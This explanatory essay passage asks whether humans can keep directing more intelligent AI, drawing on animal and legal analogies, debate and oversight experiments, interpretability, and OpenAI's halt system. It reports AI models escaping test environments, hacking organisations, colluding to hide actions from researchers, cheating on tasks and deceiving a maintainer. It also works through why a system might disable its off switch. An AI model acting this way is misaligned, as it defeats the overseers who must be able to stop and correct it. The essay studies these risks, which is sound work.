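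Copying is also much easier for AI. Raising and educating a physicist takes about 20 years, and each one has to learn the subject from the beginning. A trained AI system is a file, and every copy has all the skills of the original. In Henrich's model, perfect copying makes α zero, so skill never falls, even in a tiny population. *AGI safety from first principles* includes copying, cooperation and cultural learning among AI systems in its account of how superintelligence might develop.

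Real systems only partly fit the model, because what one copy learns while working reaches the others only if someone trains it into the next version or the copies leave each other notes, which can be incomplete or wrong. Sharing everything may not be ideal either. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and simple computer programs invent virtual objects. Groups made more complex objects than any isolated individual could in the same time, and they did best when they were large and only partly connected, and their members could easily learn from each other. Ten thousand identical copies that shared every idea at once might all pursue the same mistaken idea, though their operators could reduce this problem by dividing them into separate teams.

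AI Impacts accepts that many AI systems together could achieve what one could not. The comparison with von Neumann is therefore reassuring only while the systems are few or work separately. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem were already more like a research community than one brilliant scientist.

If the cultural explanation is right, humans have an advantage that gorillas never had. Power would come largely from taking part in a society, through jobs, legal rights, money and access to other people, and humans can decide how much of these to give to AI. AI Impacts notes that the systems' earnings will probably go to their owners, which would make it harder for the systems to build up their own power. But owners will have reasons to give their systems more access. An AI assistant that can send messages, spend money and learn from other copies is more useful than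 one that can't, and a company that doesn't allow this may lose business to one that does.

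## Cases in which the less intelligent party directs the more intelligent one

Companies that give AI systems more money, contacts and freedom to act will still want to direct them. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby", according to Dupré's *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*. Captive orangutans and wild gorillas offer no example of a weaker party directing a stronger one.

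Hinton expects any smart AI agent to quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, as Fortune (2025) reports. He thinks attempts to keep such agents submissive will fail, so he wants developers to give them something like maternal instincts. He admitted he did not know how to do this technically, according to Entrepreneur.

Geoffrey Hinton has repeated throughout 2026 that AI must be made to care about people. In May he complained that companies were competing to build more intelligence while almost nobody worked on making "beings that care about us" (Lichtenberg, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, 2026). In September he said of current systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them" (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). In October, at a festival in Tenerife, he asked whether developers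 could make a protective disposition last in a system that rewrites its own code, and he told a newspaper there that if they don't make AI care, "we're toast" (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*).

### What a crying baby controls

A newborn cannot plan, bargain or threaten. It directs its parents mainly by crying, which works because parents evolved to find crying hard to ignore. In mammals, hormones such as prolactin and oxytocin act on the brain's reward pathways and turn adults from avoiding infants to seeking them out, according to research that illuminem summarises. The parent's care comes almost entirely from its own disposition. One deep-sea octopus guarded her eggs for four and a half years without needing any signal from them.

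A baby has less power over its mother than Hinton's wording suggests, because it can rarely stop a parent who is determined to go on. When a baby screams at a vaccination, its mother holds it still. It gets its way when it cries for something she already wants to give, such as food or comfort. Hinton seems to accept that humans would have the same limited power over AI. He prefers AI mothers to AI assistants, and notes that people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (Boran, 2026, *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). If his plan worked, humans might be safe and well treated, but they would have given up the power to dismiss the AI.

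At the same conference, Hinton also compared a superintelligent AI to an adult who manages a three-year-old with sweets. That adult might well be the child's mother. The gap in intelligence is much the same as in his other comparison, in which the child directs the adult.

A parent can also stop a baby's crying without meeting the need it signals. In the nineteenth century, many American parents gave teething babies Mrs Winslow's Soothing Syrup, which contained morphine. The babies stopped crying, and some of them died. These parents presumably cared about their children but misunderstood what the silence meant. A machine that had learned to value only a lack of human complaints, or only human smiles, could deliberately bring about either one without meeting people's needs.

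Even a mother and her baby have somewhat different interests, for a reason the biologist Robert Trivers explained in 1974. Suppose more milk brings a benefit B to the baby and a cost C to the siblings its mother could have later. She is equally related to all her children, so natural selection favours her continuing to nurse only while B > C. The baby is fully related to itself but only half related to a full sibling, so selection favours its demanding more while B > C/2. If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 4, selection favours the baby demanding more milk and the mother stopping. Weaning conflicts are common in mammals, as this theory would predict. Mother and baby still have a common interest because the baby carries half of her genes, but humans and an AI system would have no such common interest unless developers created one.

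Care can also fail completely. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who wrote a famous book on raising children, left all five of his own at the Paris foundling hospital soon after they were born. Most infants there died young. Crying is even a common trigger for adults who shake or hit babies. These failures occur even though humans have been under selection for parental care throughout their history. Developers would be trying to produce similar care in a new kind of mind, perhaps with few chances to correct a mistake.

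### Whether a machine could care

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal feeling depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran, who reports Thagard's view, adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, and that simulated caring guarantees nothing once incentives change. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also objects to Hinton's talk of "beings". Lichtenberg reports that Marcus calls language models "interactive fiction" trained to predict how actual beings talk.

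Both may be right about what machines feel, but Hinton's proposal needs only a stable tendency to protect people, which might not require feelings. Fathers and adoptive parents also show that devotion doesn't depend on pregnancy. The worry about changing incentives is more serious, because a system that only sounds like a devoted parent, having been trained on many examples of them, might stop acting like one when another objective is rewarded more.

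Dupré objects that there may be no maternal instinct to copy, since many mothers bond with their babies gradually and some struggle to. This is more an objection to the name than to the plan, because if people learn to care through experience, a machine might too. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tried a small version of this, with the machine as the child. In a simulated world, people become thirsty and ask for water, and a network can either help them within two steps or earn reward from a task of its own. Sometimes the water is poisoned and the network has to replace it first. A "mother" network teaches the first network which actions are acceptable and then leaves.

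Balogh compared two ways of using the lessons. One multiplies the value of each action by a score for how caring it is. Suppose helping is worth 3 and has a score of 1, while ignoring the request has a score of 0.2. The network will then ignore the request if its own task is worth more than 15, because 0.2 × 15 = 3. The other method is a veto, which removes unacceptable actions before the network compares the rest, so no reward can make the network choose one. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

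This supports Hinton's view that developers can separate caring from capability, at least in a world with 27 kinds of situation. But the veto held because the network had no way to remove it, so it was more like a lock than an instinct. Hinton expects that caring systems "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", since they would not want people to die. That is plausible, as few parents would take a pill to stop loving their children. Balogh has no general result on whether the network would keep its care if it could remove it. Hinton also made his prediction only about "most of them", and one powerful exception might cause a disaster.

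Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the proposal a simplified version of his own. He would hardwire AI systems to pursue only the objectives people give them, within guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are*. The two plans are less alike than he suggests. Empathy leads a mother to refuse when her toddler wants a knife, whereas submission would require her to hand it over. LeCun's system would face the same conflict whenever people asked for something harmful to themselves, and people would stay in control only if it submitted.

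Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, rejected Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, Boran writes. Her objection would apply even if the AI mothers turned out perfectly, because babies grow up and run their own lives, whereas humans might remain babies permanently. Others also use the family as a model but make humans the parents. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests studying caregivers to learn how to align AI. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes controlling early systems closely, as parents do, and then gradually reducing that control. Parents do influence children who later surpass them, but their influence in old age depends on how those children feel about them and on what the law requires.

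### Cats, viruses and patients

There are several cases in which a less intelligent party directs a more intelligent one, though none is a complete model for AI. Hinton told a Canadian podcast that the only case he knew of was a mother and her baby, according to WORLD.

| Weaker party | Channel | What keeps it working | How it fails | Between humans and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | Crying, smiling | Parental dispositions, social pressure | Neglect, conflicting interests | Possible if a system's care lasts |
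| Pet | Purring, begging, eye contact | Affection, cruelty laws | Owner loses interest or overrules it | Possible, on the AI's terms |
| Parasite | Interference inside the host's body | Host cannot detect or undo it | Immunity, medicine | Possible while people can alter the system and it can't undo the change |
| Patient, owner or voter | Consent, contracts, votes | Courts, rivals, other experts | Deception, captured institutions | Exists now, but needs reliable checking |

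A cat can get a sleeping adult to wake up and feed it. In 2009 Karen McComb and colleagues recorded ten cats purring, both when they wanted food and when they did not. People who heard the recordings at the same volume judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant. Those purrs contained a high-pitched component, similar in frequency to a baby's cry, and sounded less urgent when the researchers removed it. McComb suspects that cats learn to exaggerate the sound when their owners respond to it.

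Cats therefore seem to use a human response that evolved for infants. Humans might influence an AI similarly if learning from human writing left it with unplanned responses to distress. But cats have much more influence over small matters, such as getting breakfast, than over important ones. A cat cannot stop its owner from having it neutered, moving abroad without it or taking it to a shelter. Shelters in the United States alone kill hundreds of thousands of cats and dogs every year.

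Human affection is also selective. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) lists factory farming and vivisection alongside pets and empathy when describing how people treat animals. Many people love dogs but eat pigs, although pigs are probably about as intelligent. An AI that was fond of some humans might likewise be indifferent to the rest, and those it favoured might have little idea why.

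Parasites can direct a more intelligent host without its affection. The rabies virus has five genes and no nervous system, yet it can make a friendly dog attack. It travels along the nerves to the brain and also reaches the saliva, so a bite passes it on. A fungus that infects carpenter ants makes them climb a plant and clamp their jaws onto a leaf or twig, where they die and the fungus releases its spores. In 2017, researchers found fungal cells throughout the muscles of infected ants but none in the brain.

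A virus "directs" a dog only in a loose sense, because it has no aims. An enormous number of variants arose, and natural selection kept those that spread. People could not discover how to steer a superintelligence that way, because most of the trials would fail. However, developers can read and change the numbers inside an AI system, which is far more direct access than anyone has to another person's brain. In principle, they could use that access to change what the system does without persuading it of anything.

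The history of rabies shows how a parasite can lose control of its host. Dogs never worked out what the virus was doing to them, but humans did. Louis Pasteur first gave a boy a rabies vaccine in 1885, and mass vaccination later eliminated the dog form of the disease from many countries, even though the virus had not weakened. A highly intelligent machine might likewise look for hidden controls inside itself, with the added advantage that it could study copies of itself.

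LeCun wrote that most people have no trouble leading groups who are smarter than they are, and that political, business and military leaders do it all the time (Dupré, *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*). He is right that this is common. A patient can refuse an operation that only the surgeon understands. Shareholders who could not run a chemical plant can replace the people who run it, and voters can remove a minister whose department employs thousands of specialists.

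American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, treats control over them as imperfect. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a standard legal text's observation that this control will be "incomplete" in practice because no agent is an automaton. An expert who knows more than the client can hide bad work. The usual remedies are monitoring and incentives, which work together. Suppose a surgeon would gain £5,000 from a needless operation and lose £500,000 in future earnings if anyone found out. The surgeon can expect to lose money by cheating if the chance of discovery is above 1 per cent, but below that the patient has to rely on the surgeon's conscience.

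The English surgeon Ian Paterson performed needless breast operations for years on women he had misled about their risk of cancer. They had the legal power to refuse, but they consented because they believed him. His colleagues, who were also experts, were the first to see the problem, and they raised concerns in 2003. The hospital suspended him in 2011, and a jury that relied on expert witnesses convicted him in 2017. A patient's control over a surgeon therefore depends on many people who know as much as the surgeon does and have different interests.

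People already direct AI systems in roughly this way: they give them instructions, check their work and replace those that disappoint. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) warns that deception and scheming by AI agents could prevent the people in charge from monitoring them or giving useful feedback. A more capable system would lower the chance of discovery in the arithmetic above, and it might have no career to lose. Its operators could threaten to retrain it or shut it down, but the threat would deter only a system that expects to be caught and cares about the consequences.

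Second opinions would also have to come increasingly from other AI systems, which might cover for each other. According to Ma, OpenAI's agents worked out how to cooperate in a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face and conspired to hide what they had done from human researchers. Surgeons sometimes cover for each other too, but their patients, rivals and consciences give them reasons not to. Developers could try to discourage collusion between AI systems by training them separately and rewarding them for exposing each other's faults. This might work well for a while, but nobody knows whether it would work on systems much more intelligent than their operators.

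The less intelligent party must also still be there to give directions. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers AI agents that keep running after their owners die or lose the passwords. Nobody corrects these "feralized" agents, while markets and social media continue to reward whatever behavior keeps them running. The scenario is speculative, but it identifies a weakness that doctors rarely have, since a doctor usually stops working when nobody is left to direct them, while a program may keep running.

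### Breeding for docility

Dogs and horses can overpower people but rarely do. People shaped these animals through domestication, which makes it a model of how people might prepare an AI in advance. It doesn't show how a less intelligent party could direct a more intelligent one, because people were the more intelligent party.

Domesticating a species changes what later generations are born with, which taming one animal does not do. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) raises the possibility that AI is like a tiger cub in the house that will eventually eat its owners. A hand-reared tiger may be used to people, but its ancestors were all wild, and affection in its first months does not remove the risk.

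The best-known experiment began in Siberia in 1959, when Dmitri Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut started breeding foxes from fur farms. In each generation they tested how the foxes reacted to people and bred only from the friendliest, about one male in twenty and one female in five. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups eagerly sought human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the staff, and by the twentieth, 35 per cent did. Critics pointed out in 2020 that the founding foxes came from Canadian stock farmed since the late nineteenth century, so the change probably began before the experiment.

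Even so, the fox experiment shows that breeders can produce friendly animals quickly by selecting for behaviour, without knowing which genes are involved. This is encouraging for AI developers, who also select for behaviour in systems they only partly understand. But the foxes didn't know what the test was for. A fox that hated people but understood the experiment and wanted descendants would have acted friendly. Current AI systems can sometimes recognise tests, and a test can't distinguish a system that behaves well for that reason from one that is really docile.

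No tame fox has ever become more capable than its keepers. The keepers controlled the cages, food and breeding throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether the foxes would stay friendly once they no longer needed people. If an AI became the more intelligent party, it could domesticate humans, who might then be content, as dogs are, with arrangements they had no part in choosing.

### Influence without affection or law

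Babies and pets keep their influence because the stronger party already cares about them, while patients and shareholders keep theirs largely because outside institutions enforce it. Many relationships rely on both. Hinton mentioned that mothers face social pressure as well as having instincts, and the state can remove a child from neglectful parents. The difference matters for AI because courts and hospitals can restrain an expert only while the people who run them are collectively more powerful than the expert. A superintelligence might be too capable for any human institution to restrain, and then its care for humans would be the only protection.

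Parasites seem to break this pattern. A dog with rabies does not care about the virus, and no institution makes the dog obey it. A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick much larger than itself, partly because the chick's call sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers. The chick exploits the care that the warbler has for its own young.

Both parasites succeed because the host does not understand what is influencing it. Some birds that cuckoos target have evolved to recognise and throw out the foreign egg, and humans vaccinated their dogs. A weaker party can therefore keep its influence in a third way, by acting through a mechanism that the stronger one cannot find or cannot change. This is the least suitable of the three ways to control a superintelligence, which would presumably be good at finding hidden mechanisms. If it found one that people had built into it, the mechanism would survive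 only if keeping it served the system's goals or someone could still prevent its removal.

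## How AI systems differ from a rival species

AI developers create the system they hope to direct, whereas a cuckoo exploits instincts it had no part in creating. Developers choose the system's training data, decide which answers to reward and discard versions that turn out badly. Gorillas had no such power over the ancestors of humans. If people choose a machine's aims, those aims need not conflict with human ones, and the comparison with a rival species could fail.

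### Training compared with evolution

Developers decide what to reward, but that doesn't determine what a system will pursue. Natural selection favoured the human ancestors who left the most descendants, yet few people want descendants above everything else. They want food, sex, company and status, which used to lead to descendants. Once people were clever enough to invent contraception, they could have sex without having children.

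AI training can go wrong in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. It scores 80 points if it admits that it doesn't know the other 20, but 90 if it bluffs on them and raters catch half the bluffs. Developers could cancel this gain by subtracting a point for every bluff that raters catch. But if raters catch only one bluff in ten, the penalty has to be nine points to cancel the gain, and bluffs become harder to catch as models become more capable than their raters. Hinton said in Toronto in November 2026 that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are two very different things (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

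Developers have advantages that evolution lacked. Natural selection works through one crude signal, whether an animal leaves descendants, and nobody supervised it. Developers can reward particular behaviour within minutes, describe what they want in words, and test one version before training the next. Human evolution proves that selection can produce aims other than the one it selects for, but it provides little evidence of how often developers will get that result.

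### Power without a drive to dominate

Humans also inherited a tendency toward rivalry, which machines may lack. Pinker agrees with Tooby that people who fear AI wrongly attribute this primate trait to machines. LeCun makes the same point using orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary and, in his view, have no wish to dominate anyone. Orangutans may be a poor example, since one named Ken Allen threw rocks at his neighbour, but the general point is sound because solving equations doesn't require a wish to be in charge.

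However, a machine could seek power without any such wish, because power helps with many other goals. Suppose a system earns one point for finishing a task, and its operators switch it off early in one run out of five. Its expected score is 0.8 if it leaves the switch alone, and 0.95 if it disables the switch and the effort lowers its chance of finishing to 95 per cent. A system that picks the option with the higher expected score will disable the switch. Money and computing power could also raise its chance of finishing.

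This calculation doesn't show how many real systems choose this way. It also gives little reason to expect a system with a small task to seek power, since a program booking a train ticket by noon gains nothing from controlling a country. Power is most useful for long, open-ended tasks such as running a company, and those are the tasks businesses would most like to hand over to AI.

There is already minor evidence of harmful behaviour without rivalry. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that an internal model had published a researcher's access token, a kind of password, while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. We can explain this without assuming a desire for power, so Pinker and LeCun's argument is less reassuring than it sounds, even if they are right about the motives of machines.

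### Reading a network's neurons

Developers can study the numbers inside an AI system as well as change them. For years, studying them seemed of little use. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, and one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so nobody could interpret the neurons directly.

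In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and helped find some of the original examples. The neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Other neurons seem to start detecting related things during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", even though that phrase doesn't contain "iy".

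Cammarata studied the open language model Qwen3-32B and counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure. He warns that the new percentages are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job.

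Critics think the post promises too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because identifying what one neuron does is much easier than explaining what millions of neurons compute together. Someone who knew the job titles of nine in ten employees at a bank still wouldn't know whether the bank was committing fraud. The unexplained part is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, so 2 to 4 per cent of the poles is between 65,000 and 130,000.

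*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the leading AI companies keep their models' designs secret, so no one outside those companies knows whether interpretability methods work on them. Still, even a partial map of a model's internal workings shows investigators where to look, and gorillas never had anything like it for humans.

### Stopping a system

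OpenAI has built an industrial version of Turing's idea of turning off the power. In November 2026 it announced a central system that tracks all the jobs in which its researchers run models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops by default if the halt system itself fails. This default covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alarm or pause the job depending on the risk. OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown arrangements.

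An incident two months earlier shows why the company wanted this. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted environment gained limited internet access while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot reports that the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

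Those delays would matter more with a faster machine. For a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, 35 seconds is like almost ten hours, and two and a half hours is like more than three months. A halt also depends on a person or monitor noticing that one is needed, and it stops only the copies that the company runs. If a thief stole the model file, OpenAI could not shut down the stolen copy.

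### What copying changes

Testers can copy an AI system, so they can put the same model through thousands of invented situations, changing one detail at a time, and delete the copies afterwards. They could not do this with a gorilla or a person.

The comparison with animals also understates the difficulty of control because AI systems can be copied quickly. Gorilla populations take decades to double, and human numbers also grew slowly for most of history, but an operator with enough computers can double the number of copies of a model in minutes. New models also arrive within months, while the humans gorillas faced had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years. A precaution that developers design for one model may soon have to work on a more capable one.

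Copies of an AI model share its faults as well as its skills. Suppose 1 per cent of job applicants would steal from their employer. A company that hires 10,000 of them can expect about 100 thieves and 9,900 people who might report them. Now suppose the company instead runs 10,000 copies of a model that has a 1 per cent chance of being a thief. There is a 99 per cent chance that none of the copies will steal, and a 1 per cent chance that all of them will, including those assigned to watch the others. The expected number of thieves is still 100, but the worst outcome is much worse.

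### When checking is easier than producing

People can often check work that they couldn't have done themselves. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Computer-checked proofs let people verify even arguments that no human could have found. If people could check all of a system's work this way, its intelligence would matter much less, because they could accept only the work that passed.

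Checking work fails when there is no quick test of success, as with education policy. It is also less reliable against an author who wants to deceive, because spot checks that reveal carelessness can easily miss a clever author's sabotage. Suppose a program has 10,000 lines and a reviewer has time to study 500 of them, chosen at random. If careless mistakes affect 100 lines, the reviewer has a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If a hostile author has confined the harm to a single line, the chance of seeing it is 5 per cent.

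Faults are easier to confirm than to find. A reviewer who would never have noticed a harmful line may recognise it at once when somebody points to it. Several proposals for supervising advanced AI therefore use a second AI to look for faults in the first one's work.

### Weaker judges of stronger systems

Research on scalable oversight aims to let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes debate between AI systems as one of the main methods. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing it.

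Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and several AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three short turns each. About half the human judges began with a false general belief about the subject. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser who might be defending either statement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

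| Judge | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate raised people's accuracy by 16 points, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which is not far above the 50 per cent expected from chance. They would have gained almost nine points by ignoring their beliefs and tossing a coin. Voting did better, and discussion after the debate added nothing. People who felt very sure afterwards were right about 75 per cent of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the judges.

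AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy and sharply lowered that of Gemma, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, but the drop was small enough to be chance. Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three. On panels made up of copies of one model, outvoted judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The opposite was true on panels that mixed different models. A company that wants AI systems to supervise each other should therefore avoid relying on copies of a single model.

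*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a more encouraging experiment, using problems whose answers a computer could check afterwards. A strong model tried to solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a second copy of it criticised each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In one pairing, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles by itself, while the model it judged could solve 62.5 per cent.

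The critic improved the judge's score in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that weights right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. This kind of improvement is more useful in training, because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to produce more of them. Nearly all the benefit came from the first criticism rather than later rounds of argument.

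In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the explanation is plausible. A critic helps when the judge checks the line of code it points to instead of trusting the critic as one more adviser.

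All these experiments involve modest gaps in ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often supervision succeeds as the gap grows, using four games in which one AI tries to supervise another. The estimates allow for supervision in stages, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent in debate, 13.5 per cent in the deception game Mafia, 10 per cent in a game about harmful code hidden in programs and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The rates were lower still when the supervised system was stronger.

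A chess player rated 400 points below their opponent can expect to score about 9 per cent, and in three of the four games the supervisor did little better than that. The comparison is loose, because in the supervisor's case the 400 points measure general ability, not skill at the game itself. But these rates are far too low for anyone who has to rely on supervision alone. Hinton compares the task to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult", and he expects the real difference in intelligence to be greater.

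### What no program can decide

Some critics argue that containing a superintelligence is mathematically impossible. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases this argument on Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a second program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. The second program would run for ever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run for ever. H would be wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

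No test can tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people. If such a test existed, we could use it to find out whether any program T stops. We would write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful, and test that program for harm. It would harm people exactly when T stops, because otherwise it would never reach the harmful step. But Turing proved that no test can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

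The logician Henry Rice showed in 1953 that the reasoning in this proof applies not only to harm but to any feature of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof. The theorem therefore also covers word processors and calculators. Engineers build calculators that add numbers correctly, even though no general test can determine whether an arbitrary program does so.

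They can do this because they don't have to judge every possible program, only write one whose behaviour they can follow. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result but point out that developers could build provably safe systems from parts they have already proved safe. The theorem rules out only an inspector that correctly classifies every program as harmful or harmless. An inspector that rejects every program it can't prove harmless is still possible. It would reject many harmless programs but would never approve a harmful one.

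One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples now supports this reply. To show how hard prediction is, they described tiny programs with five internal states. One was known to run for 47,176,870 steps before stopping, and nobody knew whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, made up largely of amateurs, settled every remaining case. The general problem is still impossible to solve, but people solved all the cases of that size by working on them individually.

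Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They note that engineers can prove things only about restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, and they argue that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty couldn't be so restricted. This is a serious practical objection, because developers train today's leading models instead of assembling them from proven parts, and nobody has defined harm precisely enough to prove that a program avoids it. These difficulties would remain even if Turing's theorem were false, so the theorem adds little to the case for pessimism.

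Developers can still make weaker arguments about particular systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies be required to document why a training run is safe before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a full "safety case", like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as a goal it is working towards and admits that such rigour is hard to reach because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

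### What happened in 2026

Several incidents disclosed in 2026 show that companies do not always control the AI systems they already have. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their hacking ability, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

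Other incidents affected governments and other companies. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian health statistics website in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient records. TechSpot also reports that Anthropic's agents left a test environment and hacked three organisations. Field writes that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude published malicious code and tried to deceive the software's maintainer.

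After the failed shutdown in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains its research models without live internet access and has teams of models try to escape, to find weaknesses first. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* notes that the company did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. EconoTimes also reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 escapes from test environments.

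People kept control in the sense that matters most, because they could still stop the systems, investigate and change the safeguards. There is no evidence in any of these cases that a model was trying to gain lasting power. But the systems repeatedly did things nobody had asked for, outside the limits people had set, and the record contains only the incidents somebody noticed. METR judged in October that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because those models had limited abilities, which will be less true of better models.

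### Christiano, Hinton and their critics

Paul Christiano, who pioneered RLHF and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots" as humans do on Earth today, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. Anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

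Christiano's definition borrows from the comparison with animals, but his reasons come from how companies train AI and how fast they improve it. He puts the risk of AI takeover at about 10 per cent over the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50 per cent over three years if the companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). In a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he also gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. So he seems to think that such a system would probably not take over in its first months, even if it could. He doubts that any single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will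 help to find one that does.

Hinton agrees that superintelligence is closer than he once believed and that nobody knows how to control it, so he has turned to ideas such as giving AI maternal instincts. Both men know the technology well, but their figures are judgements rather than measurements, and experts have a poor record of forecasting AI, having both overestimated and underestimated its progress.

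*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects arguments from people who doubt that AI is dangerous. It classifies the arguments by the type of mistake it finds in them, so it is hardly neutral, but it quotes the doubters at length. Some of the arguments are out of date. In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman compared work on controlling advanced AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about dangerous AI to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Advanced AI is no longer that remote, since companies now have systems that break into other organisations' computers.

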